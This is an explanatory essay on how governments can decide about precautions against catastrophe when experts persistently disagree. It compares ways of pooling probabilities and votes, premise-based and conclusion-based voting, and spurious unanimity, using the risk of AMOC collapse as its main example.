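# Deciding and acting when experts persistently disagree about catastrophe

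## Why is lasting expert disagreement about catastrophe a problem for decision-makers?

Governments, regulators and companies sometimes have to decide whether to guard against a disaster while experts disagree about how likely it is. Further research or discussion often resolves the disagreement, but sometimes experts who have seen the same evidence and listened to each other's arguments still give probabilities that differ by a factor of ten or a hundred. The decision still has to be made, and putting it off usually means going without the precaution.

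Experts disagree about how likely the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of ocean currents that carries warm water north and keeps Europe mild, is to collapse. Keating, in *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards 'collapse'?*, an explainer for the website Carbon Brief, reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) considers a collapse before 2100 unlikely, while other scientists think warming could push the currents past a point of no return within decades. In climatetippingpoints.info's *Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?* (2026), the geographer David Armstrong McKay traces a much-quoted figure of "more than 50%" for a shutdown to the personal judgment of one scientist, Stefan Rahmstorf. Fabien Roquet, a marine scientist at Gothenburg, says in Deep Sea Reporter's *Is the Gulf Stream at risk of collapsing?* that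 the overall scientific assessment is that the probability is very low. Experts disagree as widely in other fields. For example, some forecasters put the probability of human extinction from AI at about 0.1% and others at about 25%.

Lasting expert disagreement about catastrophe can delay urgent decisions. However, Martini and Sprenger (2015) note in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* that disagreement can protect a group from groupthink and keep promising alternatives under consideration.

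### Credences and the action threshold

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, from 0 to 1. Experts need to state theirs as numbers because words hide the disagreement. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan describes an exercise in which senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency assigned probabilities to the word "likely". The lowest probability they would call likely varied by a factor of about ten thousand.

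The standard way to get from a credence to a decision is to compare actions by their expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a government can buy a precaution that costs 2 and removes a risk of losing 100, measured in billions of dollars or any other unit in which the government is willing to compare the two. If the catastrophe has probability *p*, doing nothing has an expected utility of −100*p*, and buying the precaution has a utility of −2. The precaution is therefore the better choice when *p* is above 2%. This is the action threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which a given precaution is worth its cost. For a precaution that removes the whole risk, the threshold is the cost divided by the loss.

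With one trusted expert the government would now be finished. Instead it has three, equally qualified, and their credences are 0.1%, 1% and 20%.

### Three experts, five ways to combine them

| Method | Calculation | Result | Verdict at a 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.1% + 1% + 20%) ÷ 3 | 7.0% | Act |
| Median | middle value of 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 1% | Do not act |
| Geometric mean of odds | cube root of (1/999 × 1/99 × 1/4) = 0.0136; then 0.0136 ÷ 1.0136 | about 1.3% | Do not act |
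| Majority of recommendations | 0.1% and 1% fall below 2%; 20% lies above | two to one against | Do not act |
| Highest credence | largest of the three | 20% | Act |

All five methods have sensible people behind them, and the government's decision depends on which one it picks.

The arithmetic mean is the simplest case of a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. The weights add up to 1, and a government could give more weight to an expert it trusted more. Because a single high estimate can raise a linear pool so much, the government in the example would have to distrust the 20% expert heavily to bring the pool below the threshold. Even if it cut that expert's weight to 8% and split the rest evenly between the other two, the pool would stay just above the threshold.

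A geometric mean multiplies the numbers and takes a root. Here the numbers are odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Because the geometric mean responds to ratios, very low credences count for much more than in the linear pool. If the most optimistic expert moved from 0.1% to 0.01%, the linear pool would barely change, while the geometric result would fall by half, to 0.6%. If the same expert moved up to 1%, the geometric result would rise to 2.9% and the verdict would flip. A large public decision would then depend on whether one person says one in a thousand or one in a hundred, and few people could defend that distinction for an event that has never happened. The median avoids this sensitivity by ignoring how far the other estimates are from the middle one. The 20% expert could say 90% and the median would still be 1%.

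Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, choose between the averages by setting out conditions that a good method should meet. Two natural ones are that the group's probability for an event should depend only on the members' probabilities for that event, and that if all members hold identical opinions, the group should hold them too. When there are more than two possible states of the world, only linear pools meet both. They regard this as an argument that linear pooling is a fair procedure, but think the method has no good justification as a way of tracking the evidence.

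Their reason is easy to see with the three experts. Suppose everybody agrees that a new finding is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each expert triples their odds, which gives credences of about 0.3%, 2.9% and 42.9%, with a mean of 15.4%. But a government that had already averaged the experts to 7.0%, and then tripled the odds itself, would arrive at 18.5%. The answer depends on the order of the steps, so whoever controls when a finding is disclosed can change the result. The geometric mean of odds is 3.9% in either order.

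That advantage holds when experts share their information and differ only in how they interpret it, as is roughly the case in a long-running dispute. When each expert knows something the others do not, Dietrich and List favour multiplying probabilities over averaging them, because three people who each reach 90% from separate evidence together have grounds for a higher figure. Consistency in the face of new evidence is also only a modest virtue, since it does not make 1.3% the true probability.

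Averaging of any kind can also mislead. Athanassoglou and Bosetti (2014), in *Setting environmental policy when experts disagree*, imagine two experts, one who thinks a container of water is freezing and one who thinks it is boiling. If one of them must be right, an average that describes the water as tepid is the only answer known to be wrong. Similarly, none of the three experts in the earlier example believes 7.0% or 1.3%. Morgan, who has run many such interviews with scientists, generally prefers to show decision-makers the range of judgments without combining them, because when experts have very different models of the science, their average may represent nobody's judgment.

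This disagreement leaves the government facing what decision theorists call ambiguity, which is uncertainty about which probabilities are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates it with an urn of ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single assignment of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first would require red to be more likely than blue and the second would require the opposite. These people seem to prefer bets whose odds they know.

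One can represent such a state of mind with a set of probabilities instead of a single number. The encyclopedia compares this to a committee inside one head. For the government, the set would contain 0.1%, 1% and 20%, so the expected loss from doing nothing would be 0.1, 1 or 20, and the price of the precaution falls between the lowest and highest of these. The set represents the disagreement accurately, but the government also needs a rule for choosing an action. One such rule is maxmin expected utility, which judges each action by its worst expected result in the set and here means acting on the 20% expert's estimate.

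### Why the experts stay apart

Weather forecasters can improve their probability judgments because they get quick, frequent feedback. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts can check whether rain followed about 70% of the time. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) cites evidence that, for certain kinds of weather, US forecasters' personal judgments were more accurate than the statistical techniques then available. It attributes much of the poor probability judgment among experts to low "learnability", meaning too little background data and too little feedback on outcomes. People also have to pay attention to the feedback. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week but were no better than lay people at judging how often particular hands come up.

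Nobody can check forecasts of an unprecedented catastrophe against outcomes. Wright and colleagues conclude that in such cases an analyst can only make sure that a forecast is coherent, meaning that it obeys the laws of probability. Coherence can't show which of the three experts is right, because 0.1% for disaster and 99.9% against is as coherent as 20% and 80%. If the government did nothing and no catastrophe followed, that would hardly help, since the outcome would have been 99.9% likely on one view and 80% likely on the other. It would favour the optimist by a factor of only 1.25. If the government did buy the precaution, the absence of a catastrophe would not favour any of the experts, because all three predicted it.

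With so little direct evidence, experts rely on models, and the models differ. Under a middling emissions path, the latest generation of climate models projects that the AMOC will weaken by 32% by 2100, plus or minus 37 percentage points. In 2026 Portmann and colleagues gave more weight to the models that best match real-world observations and got 51%, plus or minus 8 points. In 2025 Bonan and colleagues had used observations in a different way to narrow the range, and got 18 to 43% across all emissions paths. Portmann's team reports a lower error in a standard statistical test, but as climatetippingpoints.info stresses, neither result is a probability of collapse. To estimate that probability, an expert still has to judge what happens after 2100 and how much it matters that the models lack important processes, such as the effect of Greenland's meltwater. The review article *The Probability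 of an AMOC Collapse Onset in the Twenty-First Century* examines whether current models are fit to estimate it at all. In Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'*, Laura Jackson of the UK Met Office says it is "still an open question" which projections are most likely.

Experts also set different standards for what counts as good evidence, so giving them the same papers does not bring them to agreement. Terhaar and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the AMOC had weakened since the late 1950s. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2025) objected that the study relied on estimates of heat flow at the sea surface, which are far more uncertain than direct measurements of sea temperature. Morgan found the same kind of disagreement when interviewing experts. A junior colleague would point out that an expert's answer seemed to clash with another group's work. Occasionally the expert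 had forgotten that work and adjusted the answer. More often the expert knew it well but discounted it because of doubts about how the group calibrated its instrument.

Disagreement can also persist because experts start with different priors, the credences they hold before a given piece of evidence comes in. Evidence that two experts interpret in the same way multiplies both their odds by the same factor. The odds of the experts at 0.1% and 20% differ by a factor of about 250, and will still do so after any amount of such evidence. This is harmless if the evidence is overwhelming, because both probabilities end up close to 0% or both close to 100%, but weak evidence leaves the gap about as it was. Strong evidence can be slow to arrive. Continuous measurement of the AMOC at its main monitoring line began only in 2004, and Keating cites an estimate that scientists must wait until at least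 2033 to separate the human influence from natural swings with confidence.

Experts can seem to disagree partly because they use the same word differently. Some researchers say an ocean circulation has "collapsed" when it no longer carries heat around the planet, while others mean that it has begun an almost irreversible decline towards that state, which may happen a century earlier. A government should make sure its experts are answering the same question about the same event and date before it tries to combine their judgments.

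### What catastrophe adds

Most expert disagreement is fairly easy to live with. If one forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain this afternoon and another gives 60%, someone may carry an umbrella they don't need or get wet, but they can choose again tomorrow.

Large stakes change this first by lowering the threshold. The threshold equals the cost divided by the loss, so an enormous loss reduces it to a few percent or far less, where experts' probabilities tend to differ by multiples. Credences of 0.1% and 1% are less than one percentage point apart. But if the loss in the example were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.2%, the two experts would be on opposite sides of it, and the majority would now favour the precaution.

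When a catastrophe is irreversible, decision-makers can't wait to see which experts were right, because by then precautions may no longer work. An AMOC collapse would last for hundreds to thousands of years, according to Live Science, and the currents might not recover for centuries even if the warming reversed.

A society also cannot spread its mistakes over many trials. An insurer that misjudges the fire risk on one street can make up the money on the next, but a country facing a single catastrophe loses either 0 or 100, not the 7 that the linear pool implies. Expected utility theory still applies to one-off choices, because its defenders justify it by consistent preferences rather than long-run results, but nobody can use an average outcome afterwards to judge whether the choice was sound.

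### Beliefs, tolerances and actions

Two disputes that look like disagreement about a probability are really about something else, and it pays to pull them apart early.

One kind of disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. *Risk of breakdown of Atlantic Ocean circulation*, a statement from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research on a survey of AMOC specialists, reports that two thirds of them put the chance of triggering a collapse at between 10% and 60% if the world warmed by 4°C. Kirsten Zickfeld, who led the survey, added that "such a risk is too high to be ignored". Her comment is a judgment about what a society should tolerate, not a claim about the ocean, so a reader could accept every percentage and still reject it, though few would at 10% or more. In the three-expert example, this kind of disagreement is about the 2 and the 100. Two advisers who both say 1% will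 reach different conclusions if one values the loss at 100 and the other at 1,000, and further study of the hazard won't resolve their disagreement.

The other is over what to do, which is separate from what to believe. Dietrich and List point out that members of a group can keep their own opinions and adopt a collective one only when they act on the group's behalf. A government could therefore act on 7.0% without a single person believing that figure. It could also regard 1% as the best available estimate and still buy the precaution, because it takes seriously the possibility that the 20% expert is right. Evidence about the hazard bears on the belief, but the action also depends on costs, values and what else the government could do with the money. An expert who only advises "do not act" has combined judgments about all of these, and a minister who hears only that the vote went two to one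 cannot tell how far each expert's estimate was from the threshold.

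## Should experts' beliefs be combined before the decision, or their recommendations after it?

A government that has heard its three experts must also choose when to combine their views. It can combine their beliefs and then pick the best action given the combined belief (aggregate-then-decide). Or it can use each expert's belief separately to derive a recommendation, or a valuation of each action, and then combine those (decide-then-aggregate).

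In the three-expert example, combining the experts' probabilities with the linear pool before deciding gives 7.0%, above the 2% threshold, so the government buys the precaution. If the government holds a vote instead, each expert separately compares the expected loss with the cost of 2, and they vote two to one against the precaution.

The vote ignores how strongly each expert holds a view. One expert thinks buying would waste 1.9, another thinks it would waste 1, and the third thinks it would save 18, but each has one vote. The count would be the same whether the third expert said 3% or 90%. But the linear pool stays below the threshold if that expert says 3% and crosses it at 4.9%.

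Experts can also report valuations instead of votes. The three would value the purchase at −1.9, −1 and +18, which averages to 5.0. The linear pool gives the same answer, an expected loss of 7.0 minus a cost of 2. The two always match when the experts value outcomes the same way, because expected utility is a probability-weighted sum, and averaging before or after multiplying gives the same result. The vote differs from the average because it rounds each opinion to yes or no, not because it comes later. Under standard assumptions, linear averaging is the only pooling method for which the order doesn't matter. The geometric mean of odds, for example, gives the purchase a value of −0.7.

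### Voting on reasons or on conclusions

Most decisions to act depend on more than one claim. A precaution, for example, is worth taking only if the danger is real and the precaution would work. A panel can vote on each claim and derive the decision from the results (the premise-based procedure), or vote directly on the decision (the conclusion-based procedure). *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* (Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger, 2009) illustrates the difference with a seven-member city council that can get public money for a new harbour only if existing harbours cannot meet demand and the nearby marine reserve would not be badly harmed.

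| Councillors | Is demand unmet? | Is the reserve safe? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two | Yes | No | No |
| Two | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 5–2 | Yes, 5–2 | No, 4–3 |

Each councillor is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects what follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, ask which procedure finds the truth more often. In their example, which also appears in their shorter paper *Democracy and Argument*, a university department votes on whether a colleague deserves a permanent post, which requires both good teaching and good research. They assume that every voter has the same chance of judging each premise correctly and that the voters' errors are independent. The premise-based procedure is then always more likely to reach the right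 answer for the right reasons. If a majority gets both premises right, a majority also gets each one right, but the reverse does not hold because the majorities that are right about each premise may consist of different voters.

The result is less clear if only the final answer matters. Suppose each voter is right about a premise 60% of the time and each premise is true half the time. With three voters, the formulas give the conclusion-based procedure a 73% chance of a correct decision and the premise-based procedure 71%. With 101 voters, the figures are 75% and 98%. The conclusion-based procedure favours "no", because a voter who doubts either premise votes "no". Since both premises are true only a quarter of the time, "no" is usually correct, and the procedure can be right even when voters are wrong about the premises. But when the correct answer is "yes", adding more such voters makes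 the procedure more likely to get it wrong.

Hartmann and colleagues calculate that, in a very large group, voters must be right about each premise more than 50% of the time if they vote on premises, but more than about 71% of the time if they vote on conclusions. The second threshold is higher because each voter must get both premises right, and 0.71 squared is about a half. In the cases the researchers tested, giving more weight to premises remained better even when wrongly building the harbour was worse than wrongly refusing to build it.

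When a precaution is justified only if several premises are all true, a conclusion-based vote leans towards "no", and so towards inaction. Miyashita (2021), in *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice*, proves that for such questions a premise-based vote gives a "yes" whenever a conclusion-based vote does. When any one premise is enough, a premise-based vote instead gives a "no" whenever a conclusion-based vote does.

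Many catastrophes could happen by any of several routes. Suppose three experts each fear a different route and dismiss the other two. All three want the precaution, but a panel that voted on each route separately would reject every one, two to one, and conclude that there was no danger. It is also unclear whether a government should trust a unanimous recommendation when the experts' reasons for it differ so much. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that a group can reject each of two claims separately while accepting that one or the other is true, so whoever decides how finely to divide the questions can change the result.

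These results assume that people vote exactly as they judge. In *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, de Clippel and Eliaz (2012) study voters who all want the right decision but vote strategically. These voters know that a single vote matters only when the others are evenly split, so they take into account what they could infer about the evidence from such a split. De Clippel and Eliaz prove that premise-based voting can always do at least as well as voting on the outcome. Anyone who would have voted "yes" on the outcome can submit a set of answers about the premises that implies "yes", and likewise for "no", so premise-based voting can reproduce any result of outcome voting. Sometimes it can do better, as in an example with three voters and three premises where it reduces the chance of a wrong decision from 17.2% to 12.5%. With many independent voters, the gain almost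 always becomes marginal, because strategic voters correct for the lean that keeps honest voters at 75%.

Expert panels are usually small, so the gain could matter to them. But their members are rarely independent, since they read the same papers and use the same models. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026) consider a decision-maker who knows how reliable each source is but not how the sources are correlated. If there are two possible states of the world and two actions, following the most reliable source alone gives the best guarantee. In their medical example, a treatment rule based on coughing guarantees a value of 8.5, one based on fever guarantees 6.5, and no combination of the two guarantees more than 8.5. A government facing an unprecedented catastrophe can't easily use this advice, because no track record shows which expert is the most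 reliable.

### What experts know beyond their numbers

One reason to ask experts for recommendations is that they may know things their probabilities do not convey. Suppose the 20% expert thinks disaster is already so close that the precaution would remove only a twentieth of the risk, while the other two think it would remove all of it. The expected benefits of buying are then 0.1, 1 and 1, so no expert thinks the precaution is worth its price of 2. But a government that averaged the probabilities and the estimates of effectiveness separately would multiply an expected loss of 7.0 by 68%, get a benefit of 4.8, and buy. Asking each expert to value the whole action avoids this error because it takes into account that the expert most worried about the danger is also the most doubtful about the remedy.

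Sometimes neither experts' probabilities nor their recommendations convey enough. Suppose three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each reports a 50% chance that the third will win. Neither would report 50% if they held the king, so the third player must have it and is certain to win. Any average of the two reports is still 50%, and a vote would also miss that certainty. A government relying on these players would have to ask them what they had seen.

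Experts also know more about some issues than others. An oceanographer may deserve more weight on the danger and an engineer more on the precaution, but a pool that gives each person a single weight can't easily reflect this. *Confidence, aggregation and decision* (Hill 2026) develops a rule for combining experts' confidence in their beliefs that can take account of such differences. The linear pool is a special case of this rule.

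The other main argument for votes is that one extreme report cannot easily swing them. If the 20% expert moved to 99%, the linear pool would jump from 7.0% to 33.4%, while the vote would stay at two to one. This is useful if an expert is careless or exaggerates to get a particular policy, but harmful if the expert is right. Votes are also sensitive to small changes near the threshold. If the expert at 1% moved to 2.1%, the pool would rise only to 7.4%, but the vote would flip.

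*The Robust Beauty of Majority Rules in Group Decisions* (Hastie and Kameda) compared nine group decision rules in a simulated environment. Majority and plurality votes did about as well as averaging the members' judgments, which takes much more effort, and an experiment with human judgments confirmed the main findings. This is good evidence for using votes in ordinary group choices. It is weaker evidence for using them when one kind of mistake causes a loss of 2 and the other a loss of 100, because a rule can be right most of the time and still fail in the few cases that matter most.

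### Panels that disagree about acceptable risk

Scientific panels that advise on medicines and other risks often decide by majority. Boyer-Kassem (2019), in *Scientific expertise and risk aggregation*, models the disagreements that remain after discussion as differences in members' estimates of the risk, in the highest risk they would accept, or in both. He argues that majority rule has significant drawbacks in such panels. In an earlier paper, *Scientific expertise, risk assessment, and majority voting* (Boyer-Kassem 2016), he had defended majority rule for its robustness.

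The AXA Foundation's research profile *Combining Risk Assessments for Optimal Group Decisions* describes a committee that may approve a pesticide only if the health risk is below 5%. Four experts put the risk at 4% and one puts it at 14%. They would vote four to one to approve the pesticide, but their average estimate is 6%, so averaging would reject it. Because the limit is fixed, all five are at least voting on the same thing, the size of the risk.

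Without a fixed limit, a vote mixes two kinds of disagreement. Suppose three new advisers vote on the government's precaution, and each applies a personal limit.

| Adviser | Estimated risk | Highest acceptable risk | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oceanographer | 3% | 5% | Do not act |
| Statistician | 1% | 2% | Do not act |
| Engineer | 6% | 2% | Act |

The precaution loses two to one, but the two advisers who vote against it do so for different reasons. The oceanographer thinks the risk is above the government's 2% threshold but is willing to tolerate it. The statistician would not tolerate a risk that high but thinks the actual risk is lower. Two of the three advisers therefore believe the risk exceeds 2%, and two of the three would accept no more than 2%, which is the same problem the harbour council faced. If the government applied its own threshold to the advisers' mean estimate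 (3.3%) or median estimate (3%), it would act.

The oceanographer's tolerance for risk has therefore decided a public question, which is the strongest argument against combining recommendations. Knowing how ocean currents behave gives nobody special authority over how much a country should pay to protect them. A government can avoid this by setting the threshold itself before the vote, or by asking only for the estimates, which other scientists can check and other governments can use with different thresholds. The IPCC has little choice but to provide only estimates, since it doesn't know all the decisions its reports will inform.

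Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Majority Judgment for Collective Beliefs and Science*, proposes that experts grade claims instead of voting for or against them, and that the group adopt the median grade. With an odd number of experts and one shared numerical threshold, this would give the same result as a majority vote, because the median estimate is above the threshold exactly when most of the estimates are. The original three experts would still reject the precaution. But the new advisers' median estimate is 3% and their median limit is 2%, so taking the two medians separately favours acting. It also shows the government where its advisers disagree.

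### Can one pooled number serve every decision?

A government that combines experts' beliefs might hope to do so once and use the result for every later decision. Forecasters have argued in online forums about how to combine them. One post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, considers someone who hears a probability of 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. It favours the arithmetic mean, 5.5%, over the geometric mean of odds, which gives 3.2%.

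Supporters of the geometric mean reply that it has scored somewhat better on forecasting questions whose answers are now known. Critics worry that a single extreme estimate can move it too far. Suppose one surveyor gives a house a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and another gives it one chance in ten trillion. The geometric mean is about three in ten million, which would normally seem safe, but few people would sleep in that house. Some forecasters answered that no well-calibrated expert would give such a tiny probability. Others pointed out that scientists often do, because they report the result of a calculation without allowing for the chance that the calculation is wrong.

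Whichever average is used, a single probability may not be enough. Suppose two experts put an institution's yearly chance of failing at 10% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, which implies an average lifespan of 19.8 years. But the experts' separate estimates imply lifespans of 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505 years. One participant concluded that it is better to work out the consequences of each expert's view and then average those. Another objected that this discards information, and that a best estimate should not depend on its use.

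Both have a point. For someone who trusts the two experts equally, 5.05% is the right probability of failure in the first year. It is too high for later years, because each year the institution survives is evidence for the more optimistic expert. After twenty years of survival, the probability of failure in the next year is 1.2%. Someone who applied 5.05% to each of the next fifty years would give the institution a 7% chance of surviving them all, whereas calculating the fifty-year chance of survival under each expert's view and averaging the two gives 48%.

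A government can therefore pool beliefs once for many decisions, but it has to pool the experts' whole forecasts, including how the risk changes over time and how well each precaution would work. A single averaged probability is enough to decide whether to buy one year's protection at a known price. To decide whether to build a sea wall that must last fifty years, the government also needs to know which experts' forecasts went into the average.

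## If experts agree on an action for incompatible reasons, should the agreement count?

Experts who disagree about a danger sometimes recommend the same action. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014), in *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty*, imagine a country where predators will wipe out the fish stocks if the sea warms by 3°C or more. The government can install an expensive defence, which would reduce catches if the warming turned out milder. The fishing industry expects at least 4°C and wants the defence. The technology industry expects only 2°C but also wants the defence, because it would get the contract. If the fishing industry accepted the technology industry's forecast, however, it would oppose the plan.

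Under most theories of group decision, the government should go ahead, because if every expert ranks one action above another, the decision-maker does too. This seemingly minimal requirement is the unanimity condition, which economists call the Pareto condition. The agreement about the fish is an example of spurious unanimity, which is agreement on an action or a number that rests on incompatible beliefs. A government has to decide whether such agreement counts before it can choose a method for combining opinions. When experts value outcomes in the same way, the linear pool always preserves their agreement, while the geometric mean and some more cautious methods can override it.

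### Why expected utility and unanimity conflict

In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin considers an insurer who consults a panel of experts about launching a new policy. The insurer doesn't know how to ask for probabilities, so the experts rank the possible versions of the policy, and the insurer combines their rankings into one. The combined ranking should respect unanimity and, like each expert's own ranking, maximise expected utility for some set of values and probabilities. If the experts differ in both beliefs and values, these two modest requirements generally force the insurer to copy one expert's ranking and ignore the rest, an outcome known as dictatorship.

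The economist John Harsanyi had shown in 1955 that people who share the same probabilities face no such problem. The group can value each outcome at a weighted sum of its members' values. When their probabilities differ, unanimity still forces the group's score for each action to be a weighted sum of the members' scores. Leaving aside constants, this means that for every state of the world *s* and every outcome *x*:

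*p*₀(*s*) × *u*₀(*x*) = *a*₁ × *p*₁(*s*) × *u*₁(*x*) + *a*₂ × *p*₂(*s*) × *u*₂(*x*) + …

Here *p* is a probability, *u* is the value of an outcome, *a* is the weight a member gets, and the subscript 0 marks the group.

An example shows why the equation usually has no acceptable solution. Suppose one adviser is 90% sure that warming will be severe and cares only about fisheries, while another puts severe warming at 10% and cares only about coastal towns. With equal weights, saving the fisheries if warming is severe scores 0.9 and saving the towns scores 0.1. If warming is mild, the scores are reversed. The group therefore values fisheries nine times as much as towns if warming is severe, and a ninth as much if it is mild. But someone who maximises expected utility has one value for fisheries and one for towns, and multiplies both by the same probability, so the ratio between them can't depend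 on how severe the warming is. Unequal weights don't help, because the two ratios always differ by a factor of 81. The only solution is to give one adviser no weight.

Even dictatorship fails under a stricter version of unanimity, in which one person's preference decides the matter if everyone else is indifferent. If that person is not the dictator, a group that copies the dictator will be indifferent too, which breaks the rule.

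Mongin examines one way to remove the conflict, which is to let an outcome be worth more in some states of the world than in others. The serious drawback is that nobody can then tell from the group's choices what it believes. A group that cares a lot about what happens to towns in a severe warming looks the same as one that thinks severe warming is likely.

A government with a panel of scientists has an easier solution. If everyone uses the same values, the equation reduces to the linear pool. A government that sets the values itself and asks its experts only about the hazard can therefore satisfy both requirements, though it still has to decide whether it wants to.

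### Which agreements deserve respect

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) argues that the unanimity condition is at fault. Mongin assumes that everyone involved is rational and can give good reasons for their preferences. But a preference is not itself a reason for a government to act, so the government has to look at the reasons behind it. If people's reasons contradict one another, their agreement "has no normative standing".

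The best-known illustration is a duel described in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004). Two gentlemen agree to fight. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Fighting is worthwhile only for someone who thinks his chance of winning is above five in six (about 83%), and each man puts his own chance at 85% or more. Both therefore prefer to fight, although at least one of them must be badly wrong about the odds. If society averages their values, the duel is worth −2 whoever wins, so it is worse than no duel whatever the probabilities.

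Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that society can't cite the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that society should stop it. They propose a restricted condition, under which unanimity counts only when everybody agrees on the probability of every outcome of the actions they are comparing. This restriction removes Mongin's impossibility. A group satisfies the restricted condition exactly when its values are a linear combination of its members' values and its probabilities are a linear combination of their probabilities. This gives the linear pool a new justification, based on respect for a limited kind of agreement.

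The restricted condition would let a government disregard the agreement about the fish, but a less demanding test would not. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that unanimity should count if some single belief, held by everyone, could justify everyone's preference. No such belief exists for the duel, since the gentlemen's chances of winning can't both exceed five in six. But if everybody expected 4°C of warming, the fishing industry would want the defence and the technology industry would presumably still want the contract. The test therefore rejects agreements that amount to a bet between the parties, in which one side can gain only if the other is mistaken, but accepts those that everyone would still support if they all shared one side's belief.

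Agreement about a probability can be spurious too, and the restricted condition doesn't detect this. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2024) gives an example from Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in which Ann and Bob both start with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49% for three possible states of the world. Ann privately learns that the third state is false, and Bob privately learns that the first is false. Each now gives 4% to the middle state and 96% to the other remaining state. They both favour an action that succeeds in the first and third states, they agree that its chance of success is 96%, and the linear pool also gives 96%. But between them they have ruled out both of the states in which it succeeds. The paper points out that a planner could discover this from the probabilities alone, because each person gives a probability of zero to the state they have ruled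 out. Experts in a long-running dispute have usually shared most of their evidence, so they are less exposed to this problem than Ann and Bob.

*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) restricts unanimity further, to cases where everyone holds the same beliefs about every event. It also requires the group to revise its probabilities consistently when news arrives. The only continuous methods that meet both requirements average values linearly and probabilities geometrically. Averaging probabilities linearly fails because the result depends on whether the group averages before or after the news. In Dietrich's version of the duel, the gentlemen learn that one of them has no superior weapon after all, and under linear averaging that order alone determines whether the group favours fighting.

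### Agreement among experts who share the same values

Spurious unanimity can occur even when everyone agrees about values. *Disagreement Aversion* (Bommier, Fabre and colleagues, 2022) describes a chief executive considering a project that will return −10, 0 or +10. One expert is certain that it will return 0. Another gives −10 and +10 a 50% chance each.

| Belief about the project | −10 | 0 | +10 | Expected return |
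|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Expert 2 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| More pessimistic chance at each level | 50% | 50% | 0% | −5 |

Both experts think the project is exactly as good as doing nothing, so under the unanimity condition the executive must be indifferent too. But they disagree about everything that could happen. A cautious executive might worry that Expert 1 is right about the lack of profits and Expert 2 about the danger of losses.

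The calculation in the table's last row reflects this worry. For each level of return, the executive takes the lower of the two experts' chances of doing at least that well. The experts put the chance of at least 0 at 100% and 50%, so the executive uses 50%. They put the chance of +10 at 0% and 50%, so the executive uses 0%. That leaves an even chance of −10 or 0, which is worth −5. This is the limiting case of the rule that Bommier and colleagues propose. A milder version averages the square roots of the two chances at each level and squares the result, which values the project at about −1.5.

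The result depends on the order of the steps. To average expected utilities, an executive calculates the project's value according to each expert, which is 0 in both cases, and then combines the two values. Any sensible average of 0 and 0 is 0, so caution about the experts' disagreement can't affect the result. An executive who averages distributions combines the experts' probabilities before calculating the value, so caution about their disagreement can still affect it.

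The same example shows why aversion to disagreement conflicts with unanimity. A disagreement-averse decision-maker, as the paper defines one, strictly prefers a certain outcome to an action if no expert thinks the action is better and the experts disagree about its possible results. Such a decision-maker must therefore reject the project, but unanimity requires being indifferent to it. One can always construct a case like this when there are three or more states of the world.

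Bommier and colleagues also prove that averaging distributions and averaging expected utilities are guaranteed to give the same answer only if the average is linear. Someone who wants to be cautious about disagreement must therefore choose between them. The choice makes no difference if only the best and worst outcomes are possible, as when the government with three experts does nothing and loses either 0 or 100. It starts to matter when intermediate outcomes are possible and an expert can be more optimistic than a colleague about some of them and more pessimistic about others.

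In one of the paper's examples, a planner chooses how much to cut greenhouse gas emissions, on a scale from 0 to 0.9. Expert 1 is sure that the climate's sensitivity to these gases is moderate. Expert 2 gives a 60% chance that it is high and a 40% chance that it is low. On the paper's assumptions about costs and damages, the best cut is 0.5 according to Expert 1 and 0.475 according to Expert 2, and the linear pool gives 0.49. A planner who averages expected utilities chooses smaller cuts as they become more cautious, because Expert 2 foresees worse damages but also expects cuts to achieve slightly less. Maxmin expected utility, the most cautious rule of this kind, gives 0.475. A planner who averages distributions chooses larger cuts as they become more cautious, reaching 0.575 at the limit.

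### If one of the experts must be right

A cut of 0.575 is larger than either expert recommends, and both agree that 0.5 would be better. If either is right, the planner has chosen an option that is worse in expectation. Similarly, the executive who values the project at −5 would pay 4 to get out of it, though both experts value it at 0. If either expert is right, the 4 is wasted. This is a powerful defence of the unanimity condition, because overriding all of one's advisers looks perverse when one of them must be right.

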